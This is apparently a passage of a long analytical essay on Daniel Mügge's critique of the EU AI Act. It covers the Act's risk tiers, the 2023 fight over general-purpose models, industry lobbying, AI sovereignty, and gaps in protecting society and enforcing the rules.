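# Daniel Mügge on the EU AI Act: its politics, design and likely effects

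## Who Daniel Mügge is and what the AI Act does

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on others according to the danger they pose, and sets separate rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Daniel Mügge, Professor of Political Arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam, has written about it since 2021. As a political economist, he studies who has the power to shape a rule and who gains from it.

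### From banks and statistics to AI

Mügge studied finance before he turned to AI. His dissertation on European financial markets won a prize in 2009 for the best political science thesis in Europe, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Daniel Mügge, professor of Political Arithmetic* (2016). It became the book *Widen the Market, Narrow the Competition*, which linked the creation of the EU's capital market to the interests of large banks. In 2014 he edited a volume on Europe's role in setting global financial rules after the 2007 crisis. Regulating finance resembles regulating AI because in both fields firms know the business better than officials do, and products cross borders more easily than rules do.

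Mügge's chair is named "Political Arithmetick", a term coined by William Petty, a seventeenth-century Englishman who surveyed Ireland so that England could rule it more effectively. In his profile at ACES, the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies, Mügge explains that he revived the term because governments still count things for a purpose while presenting the results as neutral. Between 2015 and 2021 he led FickleFormulas, a project on the politics behind economic indicators. According to *Fickle Formulas*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, the team planned to compare the formulas for key indicators in Britain, the United States, France and Germany, and to study economic measurement in four large emerging economies.

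In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2021), Mügge argued that nobody can measure unemployment objectively, because someone first has to decide who counts as out of work. Similar decisions determine whether GDP includes unpaid labour and whether inflation includes house prices. One of the project's studies, which he wrote with Juliette Alenda-Demoutiez, concerned South Africans who had given up looking for a job and so were no longer counted in the unemployment rate. Mügge objected that such figures hide contestable choices, though he did not want to abolish them. He later made much the same complaint about technology.

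Mügge's move to AI became official in March 2022, when the Dutch Research Council gave him €1.5 million for "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Global Interdependence", or RegulAite for short (ACES, 2022). AIhub's *Researching EU regulation around AI* (2022) describes a five-year plan, starting in September 2022, to map how far effective EU rules depend on what others do, chiefly the United States and China, and then sketch scenarios for how the EU might respond.

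Mügge's broadest statement of his views is *The AI Matrix*, a short book with Regine Paul of the University of Bergen and Vali Stan that appeared in print in December 2025. They treat AI systems as products of unequal power. A few companies own the computing infrastructure and the data, and they use both to entrench their position. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing ties other countries to one supplier or the other. Grand stories about an unstoppable AI revolution, whether hopeful or gloomy, help to mobilise money and favourable rules in these fights. The University of Bergen's *New book unpacks the global politics of AI tech transformation* adds that the three find extraction and concentration everywhere but expect local institutions and local resistance to make the pattern vary from place to place. The chapters cover American and Chinese AI and the uneven effects on sectors, workers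 and the rest of the world. None is devoted to the EU or its law, so Mügge's argument about the AI Act has to come from his articles and essays.

The book and those articles share the premise that governments can and do steer AI through rules, investment and purchasing, and may also refuse it. At the book's launch, he told the University of Amsterdam that people should not think of AI as a "technological meteor that has hit planet earth". If governments do have these choices, a law on AI is both a technical response to a new technology and a record of whose aims prevailed.

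Mügge's premise is reasonable, though it can be pushed too far. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no chapter on general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators could no longer leave such models out, so in this case the technology set the agenda. Governments, parliamentarians and companies then fought through 2023 over what the rules would require and of whom. The premise applies best to this second stage.

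### His texts on the Act

His main writings on the subject, in order of appearance:

- November 2021: in *Cooperation à la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation*, a London School of Economics blog essay, he advises the EU to choose its partners issue by issue.
- January 2022: *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, is his first full account of how one jurisdiction's rules depend on what others do.
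- January 2023: in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, he asks what happens when officials treat AI chiefly as a security matter.
- 2024: in *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?*, in the same journal, he sorts EU strategy along three trade-offs.
- 2024: *Regulatory interdependence in AI*, a handbook chapter, extends the 2022 argument to countries that mostly take their rules from others.
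- February 2025: Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, ask whether the EU's retreat from strict rules is adaptation or surrender.

How far each text can be relied on depends partly on its date. The first three concern the Commission's draft, and the journal had accepted the third by September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 2024 article covers Commission strategy since 2018 and the negotiations on the Act. Only the essay with Leevi Saari, a doctoral researcher at Amsterdam, discusses the adopted law, and it is a short commentary on the politics at the time.

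### What the Act requires

In the University of Amsterdam's *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), Mügge said that the AI Act prohibits harmful applications, tries to prevent discrimination when algorithms help to make decisions about people, and seeks to hold powerful models to account. This fairly summarises the law's aims but leaves out its method, which the EU borrowed from the product safety law that also covers toys and lifts. A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities check the market afterwards.

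How much a company must show depends on how its AI system is used. Most accounts describe four levels of risk. The highest covers practices that the Act forbids outright, such as a system that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The third carries duties of openness. For example, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. The lowest covers everything else, such as spam filters, and carries almost no duties under the Act. In his January 2022 essay, Mügge counts three tiers in the draft because he groups the third and fourth levels together as "low-risk" applications.

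Most of the Act concerns the second level. A system can fall into this level by being a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or by serving one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which include hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and policing. The maker of software that ranks job applicants, for example, must identify and reduce its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. An employer that uses the software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell its workers about the system.

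A list of uses is easy to apply when a product has one use, but harder to apply to a large language model, which may be part of both a spam filter and a hiring tool. The list also becomes outdated. In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, Siddharth Yadav (2025) of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, counts rigid categories among the law's weaknesses but otherwise regards the tiered approach as a possible template for other states.

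For that reason the final Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, agreed in a late bargain in 2023. Whatever customers later do with a model, its developer must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a rough proxy for capability. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this as a shift from reacting to harm towards anticipating it, but they doubt that the rules will be easy to enforce or will keep up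 with the technology.

The law divides responsibility mainly between "providers", who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Importers and distributors have smaller duties. Providers are covered wherever they are based, so an American firm that sells hiring software in the Netherlands is a provider under the Act. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people inside it use a system's output. In his 2021 essay, Mügge asked what use EU rules against discrimination in CV-sorting would be if clients could turn to services based in the United States. The draft already covered that case on paper, so his question is stronger as one about enforcement, since a European authority may struggle to detect the discrimination and hold a distant company accountable. The law does not cover military, defence or national security uses.

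Enforcement is also split. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states supervise most other systems, including nearly all the high-risk ones. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes two further bodies, an AI Board where member states coordinate and a Scientific Panel of independent experts that can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for most other breaches are capped at €15 million or 3%.

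### How the proposal became law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then have to agree on it. Each adopts its own version of the text. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed meetings between small teams from the two institutions, rather than by passing drafts back and forth in formal readings. The Commission also attends, to broker a deal and defend its draft. The teams work from a four-column table that shows the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's wording of each clause, with the last column for compromises. Officials settle the easy clauses beforehand and leave the contested ones to the politicians, who often trade concessions on one clause for concessions on another in a long final session. Both institutions then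 vote on the result, which they rarely reopen.

This procedure makes it hard to tell whose aims prevailed. The opening positions and the final law are public, but the bargaining in between is mostly hidden unless someone leaks a draft or talks afterwards. Mügge (2024), in *What is the point of AI made in Europe*, compares the public texts. The Parliament had proposed amendments on environmental damage and on help for people who lose out from digitalisation, and little of this reached the final version. The comparison is good evidence of what the Parliament failed to get, but it cannot show whether governments, company lobbyists or the Parliament's own negotiators let the amendments go.

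The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in the final trilogue |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | The Parliament, then the Council, approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
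| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI "nudification" apps begins to apply |

The Act has been law since August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and Clifford Chance's *The EU introduces new rules on AI liability* (2025) still gave 2 August 2026 as the date for many of them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then changed the dates. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, described the proposed change as a 16-month extension for high-risk systems and a significant retreat. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the final dates as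 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2026, the company that sells software for ranking job applicants has another year before it must meet the Act's high-risk duties, and no authority has yet had occasion to enforce them.

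## Whose interests the Act serves: sovereignty, lobbying and the 2023 negotiations

European officials have long defended their AI policy in the name of sovereignty, the ability to decide for oneself how to develop and use a technology. Mügge objects that almost anyone can invoke the term, including both a minister who subsidises a German AI company and a campaigner who wants to restrict that company. In *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?*, he divides AI sovereignty into three choices and examines what the EU chose in each case.

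### Three choices behind one word

The first choice is between jurisdictional and citizen sovereignty. Jurisdictional sovereignty is the EU's independence from other powers, chiefly the United States and China, and Mügge describes it as a "happy marriage" between European authorities and European tech companies. Citizen sovereignty is people's control over technology, which may mean siding with citizens against companies, including European ones.

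Europe must also decide whether to try to win a global AI race or to use its independence to stay out of one. People who believe that prosperity depends on AI, and that the winner takes nearly everything, will want Europe to move faster, while those who worry more about inequality, duller jobs and environmental damage may want it to put its effort elsewhere. Finally, AI sovereignty can serve Europeans alone or include duties to people in other countries. Mügge's examples of such duties are taking account of the environmental damage Europe's AI does abroad, no longer draining poorer countries of AI talent, and limiting the outsourcing of the most degrading work in the supply chain.

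Mügge read the Commission's strategy papers from 2018 onwards, including the 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI, its 2021 update and the 2020 White Paper. The slogan "AI made in Europe" recurs in them. The Commission wrote in the White Paper that a race for global leadership was under way, and it wanted society to adopt AI faster so that Europe could catch up. Mügge found hardly any criticism of commercial motives. The Commission acknowledged the mining and electricity that AI requires but showed little willingness to slow down. He concludes that the EU put independence from rival powers above citizens' control, accepted the race and largely neglected people outside its borders. In his view, these were political choices, not technological necessities.

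This is a fair reading of the strategy papers, but such papers are meant to win money and support for a programme, so talk of a race is to be expected. The Commission's 2021 draft law also binds European companies and forbids some things they might like to sell. Mügge's first finding therefore fits the strategy better than the Act.

The two kinds of sovereignty also overlap. *Searching for harmonised rules* (2025), a book chapter on the final law, describes the Act as partly a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms. A rule that restrains Google can both make the EU more independent and protect its citizens better. The EU has to choose between these aims only when the company is European. Mügge came close to this point in his March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, when he said that tough rules are easier to impose on companies from elsewhere.

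### What Parliament asked for and what it got

Mügge's evidence from the negotiations is what happened to Parliament's amendments on the environment and on those who lose from digitalisation. He writes that what survived of them lacks "concreteness and teeth". He does not name the clauses in his essay, but a comparison of Parliament's June 2023 text with the adopted law mostly supports his claim.

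*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that Parliament wanted every AI system and every general-purpose model to follow a set of principles that included social and environmental well-being. The final Act puts this principle in its preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but creates no duty. Parliament also wanted developers of general-purpose models to reduce foreseeable risks to the environment. The Act requires them to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical files, which authorities, but not the public, can request. It names environmental protection among its purposes and provides for technical standards on energy use, but it does not oblige developers to use less energy.

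Parliament would have given workers who lose from digitalisation more say. Employers would have had to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before introducing a high-risk system such as software that ranks staff for promotion. The final text only requires employers to inform the representatives and the affected staff.

A third clause, which Mügge's essay does not mention, supports his point about people outside the EU better than his own examples do. Parliament wanted the Act's bans to cover European companies that sell forbidden systems outside the EU. The final Act drops this, so a European firm may still export a system it could not legally sell at home.

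### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The most bitter dispute of the negotiations concerned the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mügge's March 2024 essay does not mention it, and in the 2025 interview he says only that the EU seeks to hold these models accountable for problems like harmful content. The account below therefore comes from other sources.

In its 2021 draft, the Commission asked companies that supply models to do little more than cooperate with the firms building on them. The national governments then changed course several times. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, excluded general-purpose AI. France, which chaired next, extended some of the high-risk duties to it. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council agreed to keep that extension but left the details to a later decision. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*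 points out, a developer could have escaped these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. By June Parliament had replaced this with separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers would have to look for and reduce any harm their models might do to people's health, safety and rights, to nature or to democratic institutions, and involve independent experts in the work. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

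In the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, worked towards a compromise that would apply stricter rules only to the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy rejected it on 10 November, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of the meeting two hours early, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German parliamentarian Axel Voss, said the chance of a deal at that point was 10% at most.

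On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted a code of conduct for general-purpose models instead of rules in the law, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The law would regulate only applications. For example, it would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023).

The best argument for this position came from Arthur Mensch, head of the French start-up Mistral AI. Mensch compares a model to the programming language C, in a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. People write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair a bias it finds. If the law regulates only uses, every customer has to test for the same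 defect, and none of them can remove it at the source. Rules for models apply to a handful of developers and help everyone who builds on their work.

The deal of 8 December kept binding duties in two tiers and applied the safety duties only to the upper tier, which starts at 10²⁵ training operations. Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the threshold. A threshold of 10²¹ would have put nearly every language model of commercial interest in the upper tier.

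The chosen threshold at first kept Europe's own developers out of the upper tier. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, only GPT-4 crossed it in March 2024. Training runs have grown since, and many more models now cross it. The Commission can also change the threshold or place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

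### Who moved the negotiators

Shortly before the December 2023 deal, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Byte by byte* that members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. That is two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Of 97 meetings held by senior Commission officials, 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff.

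The group has a cause to advance and chose the categories itself, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by a few disputed classifications. It is harder to establish what the meetings achieved. Of Parliament's 277 meetings, 225 took place before the vote in June, and Parliament then adopted the strictest rules for general-purpose models that any of the three institutions had proposed. The campaigners reply that the lobbying had already worked, because Parliament gave up the idea of classifying such systems as high-risk by default. A better test is to compare what companies and governments demanded during the final negotiations with what the Act contains.

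| Demand in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy: a code of conduct instead of rules for models | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to meet them |
| Google: no special tier for the most capable models | A special tier |
| Google and Microsoft: no duty of openness for text chatbots | Chatbots must make clear that they are machines |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | A public summary of training material, though no list of individual works |
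| Microsoft: no mandatory role for independent experts | Developers must test the most capable models but may do it themselves |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: less reporting on environmental impact | Energy use recorded in files that only authorities can request |

Industry failed to prevent the regulation of models but got its way on outside checks and the environment. Corporate Europe Observatory's verdict that companies "successfully captured" the process is too strong for the upper tier, models that pose systemic risk, but closer to the truth for the lower tier, where negotiators dropped the duty to reduce risks and kept mainly transparency duties. Developers who publish their models under an open licence are exempt even from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

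Before this fight began, Mügge had explained why such access might be effective. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, he argued that officials eventually catch up with industry on most technologies, but that AI changes too quickly for that, so developers' knowledge advantage is permanent. Officials also struggle to judge what AI will be capable of, and so which advice they need. Companies can exploit this to sell governments things they do not need or to promote superfluous rules. The more uncertain officials are, the easier it is for companies to capture regulation, so that it serves the industry it was meant to control. Mügge thought the problem would last unless governments built up their own expertise.

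He was writing mainly about security, where a company gains by exaggerating a threat and may want more regulation, whereas the companies lobbying in 2023 mostly wanted less. His mechanism can still explain part of what happened. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the same four-column format the negotiators used, with its own wording in the column reserved for compromises. Few officials, and no campaign group, could draft that much text.

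Researchers both inside and outside the AI companies helped shape the computing threshold, the most technical element of the bargain. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of regulating by computing power to a research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and notes that a prominent paper of July 2023 suggested an exact figure. Its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Officials could draw on researchers outside the companies, but even this advice was not wholly independent of the industry, which supports Mügge's point about dependence.

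The role of Europe's own start-ups fits the expertise argument less well. Mistral had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation of AI when he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the German developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The group believes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Wang (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis from Peking University based on published documents, lobbying records and press reports. Wang argues that lawmakers resisted the American companies until June 2023 and gave way once European firms stepped in. He attributes the start-ups' influence to their access to their own governments, the credibility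 of their information and their closeness to European values.

A thesis of this kind cannot settle what happened in private, and Berlin may have been looking for a champion before one came to lobby. In April 2023, before most of those meetings, officials in the German economy ministry were already recommending in an internal memo that the ministry make itself visible in AI. Either way, nationality and political connections seem to have mattered more than superior knowledge, which would have given Google more influence than a company of 22 people.

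That weakens Mügge's account of capture and strengthens his account of sovereignty. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the three governments resisted essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which is the "happy marriage" he describes. Parliament objected to this alignment, so his phrase fits the large member states better than the EU as a whole. France and Germany were still working with Mistral in November 2025, when the German digital ministry (BMDS) announced a French-German partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP, and Mensch declared that Europe must own its AI future.

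It is questionable how European the champions were. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied on the Act, and lighter rules for models also helped American developers. Governments had nearly blocked the law for the sake of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Within a year of the deal, in 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped training large models of its own, according to Bits&Chips' *The European AI stack*. Mistral carried on, and in early 2026 it borrowed €830 million for a data centre near Paris.

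### Investing without racing

In 2024 Mügge criticised the EU for joining an AI race. A year later, in the University of Amsterdam interview, he called for what looks like the same policy, saying that the EU "must invest in its own tech industry" so that critical technologies are developed in Europe.

The two positions are compatible, because Europe can reduce its reliance on American firms without trying to lead the world in AI. In February 2025, Mügge and Saari distinguished people who call for deregulation so that European companies can beat others on price and quality from people who want public policy to end Europe's reliance on American firms. They called European capacity "a matter of crucial importance" because Washington could use that reliance for extortion, for instance by withholding security updates for Windows. Mügge also opposed loosening the AI Act for the sake of competitiveness,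 and pointed to the inequality, stress and shorter lives that accompany American growth. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI is about politics* (2026), he still held that people should use AI where it makes everyone better off and reject it where it does not.

Mügge's aims are consistent, but he leaves the means vague. He does not say which technologies count as critical, how much Europe should spend on them or who should control the companies it funds. Without such conditions, public money for Mistral serves jurisdictional sovereignty but leaves citizens no better off. Others have gone further. The essays in the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) call for investment that challenges concentrated power and benefits the public. Moës (2026), in *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, offers a framework for judging the Commission's AI projects by the kinds of independence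 they bring, and applies it to the planned AI "gigafactories". Moës argues that purely economic arguments hide conflicts between those kinds of independence. Mügge had already made a similar point about the word "sovereignty".

Those who want Europe to compete have a serious answer to Mügge. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, sees Europe's lack of large cloud companies and the American lead in general-purpose models as the latest in a series of missed technological waves, according to the AI Now Institute. If the best models raise productivity across the economy, a continent without them grows poorer and has less to spend on the well-being that Mügge wants to protect. A Europe that doesn't compete also depends on foreign companies continuing to sell to it. In June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic cut off all users outside the United States from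 its two most advanced models overnight, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). "Europe 2031", a scenario written before the order, had described such a cutoff happening in 2029, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). On this view, citizens cannot control a technology that a foreign government can switch off, so citizen sovereignty depends on jurisdictional sovereignty.

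The episode is a strong argument for building European capacity, but a weak one for lighter rules. ICLE itself doubts that Europe will catch up with the leading models, and recommends more secure and varied dependence on allies. There is little evidence that the AI Act drives companies away. In *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) counts 74 European AI companies that have left because of the Act, and cites an acquaintance who counted 136 start-ups. Neither list shows how the firms' reasons were established, and most of the Act's duties had not yet begun to apply. Siemens is a better example. Its chief executive said that much of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, Erixon reports. Michael McNamara is Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Omnibus, the part of the Digital Omnibus package that amends the AI Act. In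 IAPP's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*, he denied that regulation is what really holds European AI back.

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that Europe should invest far more and build its own infrastructure, but that it would lose democratic oversight and credibility if it deregulated. Mügge held a similar view by 2025. The Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026, days before the American order. Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* complains that hype about AI had by then crowded out discussion of what technology Europe should develop, who should develop it and for what purpose.

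## What the Act protects and whether it can be enforced

In his March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Mügge said that the AI Act mostly protects individual rights and "falls short in tackling systemic issues", such as AI's role in spreading misinformation. He added that others worry about education and about young people's attention spans and mental health. A month earlier, he and Leevi Saari had questioned whether the EU still had the will and the means to enforce its digital rules.

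### Harm to individuals and harm to society

Mügge's remarks are brief, but they amount to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Act mostly protects the rights of individuals.
2. AI's effects on democracy, education and mental health fall on society as a whole.
3. The Act therefore leaves these effects largely unaddressed.

The first premise is close to the truth. In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung similarly object that the Act's risk categories define risk narrowly, as danger to "health, safety or fundamental rights". In 2019 the Commission's own expert group had recommended considering "both individual and societal risks", but the Commission largely ignored the group's advice on democracy and the rule of law. Parliament later added references to both, which Smuha and Yeung dismiss as "little more than rhetorical flourishes".

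Mügge may even be too generous here. The Commission's draft imposed duties on companies but gave no rights to people affected by AI. Under the final Act, they can complain to an authority and, for most high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision. Gstrein and colleagues describe the Act as a hybrid, mostly product safety law with some protection of fundamental rights.

The conclusion needs more support, because protecting individuals often protects society as well. A ban on manipulating voters, for example, also protects the election. Harms that are too small or too diffuse for any one person to complain about are harder to address. If grading software gives 1% of 10,000 pupils the wrong mark, a hundred pupils have a grievance, and each can point to an exam paper. A chatbot that leaves five million pupils slightly worse at writing may do far more damage in total, but no pupil could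 prove the harm, because nobody knows how well that pupil would otherwise have written.

### An exam grader and a homework chatbot

Software that grades exams is on the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems meant "to evaluate learning outcomes". Its maker has the same duties as a maker of hiring software, such as checking the training data for bias and registering the product in an EU database. A state school must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the software. These rules help pupils who might otherwise get a wrong or biased mark, but they do not help if every school in a country buys the same software and teachers start training pupils to score well with it.

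A chatbot that explains algebra and helps with essays is usually not on the list, because it is not used to decide a pupil's grades, admission or level. Since August 2026 its provider has had to make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious, and to mark its output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Products already on the market had until 2 December to add this marking. The Act also bans systems that exploit children's age in seriously harmful ways.

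None of these duties concerns whether pupils still learn to write. A label may achieve little even against persuasion. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface says that AI can sway people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

Because the high-risk list depends on what a system is for, a small change can move a product onto it. A tutoring program that scores answers and uses the scores to choose the next lesson is probably high-risk. A lecturer who pastes essays into ChatGPT and asks for marks is using a general chatbot as a grading system. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association warned in spring 2026 that this informal practice could break the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. He also feared that universities across Europe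 would lose intellectual diversity by relying on the same American models. The high-risk duties address his first worry but not the second, which is a societal harm of the kind Mügge had in mind.

### What "society as a whole" covers

A defender of the Act can answer Mügge with its definition of systemic risk. This is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models. If the homework chatbot runs on such a model, the model's developer must assess and reduce these risks even if no one has identified an individual victim.

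In practice officials have a narrower set of dangers in mind. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from July 2026, lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Manipulation bears on democracy, but the list omits poorer schooling. A developer could also argue that damage to pupils' writing is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker ones write passable essays too. Smuha and Yeung think the definition itself is flawed, because even simple rule-based systems can pose systemic risks.

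The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, fills part of the gap. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their harmful effects on public debate, elections, minors and mental well-being. These duties cover much of the misinformation that worries Mügge, because AI-written falsehoods often spread through such platforms. They do not cover a chatbot that pupils use outside a large platform or search engine.

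Mügge's claim about democracy is therefore too strong. The high-risk list even includes systems intended to influence elections, though not a general chatbot that sways voters without anyone intending it. He is partly right about mental health, since large platforms have duties that makers of stand-alone chatbots mostly lack. His claim about education is almost entirely right.

That last gap is defensible because the EU treaties leave the content of teaching to the member states, and a ministry that wants pupils to write unaided can keep chatbots out of class without the EU's help. Mügge does not say in the interview what the Act should have required instead.

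Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) draws on environmental law for its concrete proposals. For the homework chatbot, they would mean an impact assessment open to public comment and a public body that gathers independent evidence about what pupils learn. A parents' association could also go to court without first showing that a particular child had been harmed. These measures would partly answer Mügge's complaint that the new rules "do not empower society" to steer digitalisation.

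The final Act offers something weaker, an Advisory Forum in which civil society and other groups advise the authorities. The Future of Life Institute reported that in spring 2026, seven months after applications closed, the Commission had still not set up the forum, and 35 organisations and researchers were asking when it would.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Mügge assumes that the Act protects individuals. Smuha and Yeung doubt even that, because so much depends on companies' own judgement. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks to a level that they themselves judge "acceptable". A company could decide that misgrading 2% of pupils who write in a second language is acceptable, even though those pupils might well disagree.

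Companies certify their own compliance for nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems. They sign a declaration, attach the same CE mark used on toys, and start selling. Only certain biometric systems need approval from an outside body. An authority can evaluate a product later, but only if it has grounds to suspect a risk.

Authorities will also presume that companies comply with the Act if they follow technical standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Smuha and Yeung expect these standards to determine how much protection people get in practice. They doubt that committees made up mainly of engineers, many from large companies, can turn a fundamental right into something measurable.

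Their evidence comes from other products. They cite Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy safety in the EU, where manufacturers certify themselves, and the United States, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Recalls also depend on how thoroughly inspectors check, so the figure is at best a rough guide to danger.

Outside certification can fail too. A German certifier approved breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone, because it had audited the company's quality system without inspecting the implants. An outside check of grading software would be useful only if the checker tested the software on real exam papers.

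This criticism weakens Mügge's first premise but supports his conclusion. A company that assesses its own product has some reason to avoid misgrading a pupil, who may complain, but almost no reason to look for damage that nobody can trace to the company.

### The retreat Mügge and Saari described

In February 2025 Mügge and Saari argued that the EU's rules were too ambitious for the resources it had to apply them, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act had stalled. The Commission had also just shelved the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people harmed by AI show who was to blame and get compensation. Mügge and Saari saw this less as coordinated deregulation than as a failure to gather enough support.

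The loss affects the misgraded pupil, who can complain to an authority but gets no help from the Act in claiming damages. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

Mügge and Saari's other example was the codes of practice, detailed guidance on how to comply with the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said the codes would mostly "help and support" AI companies. Mügge and Saari thought officials were widening loopholes to weaken the law "without changing its letter".

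Mügge and Saari attributed the retreat to three forces. Two were the rival camps of competitiveness and digital sovereignty. The third was institutional inertia, which weakened both camps because the member states had deliberately built the EU without a strong executive. They did not predict which camp would win or whether any coherent policy would emerge.

### The Omnibus

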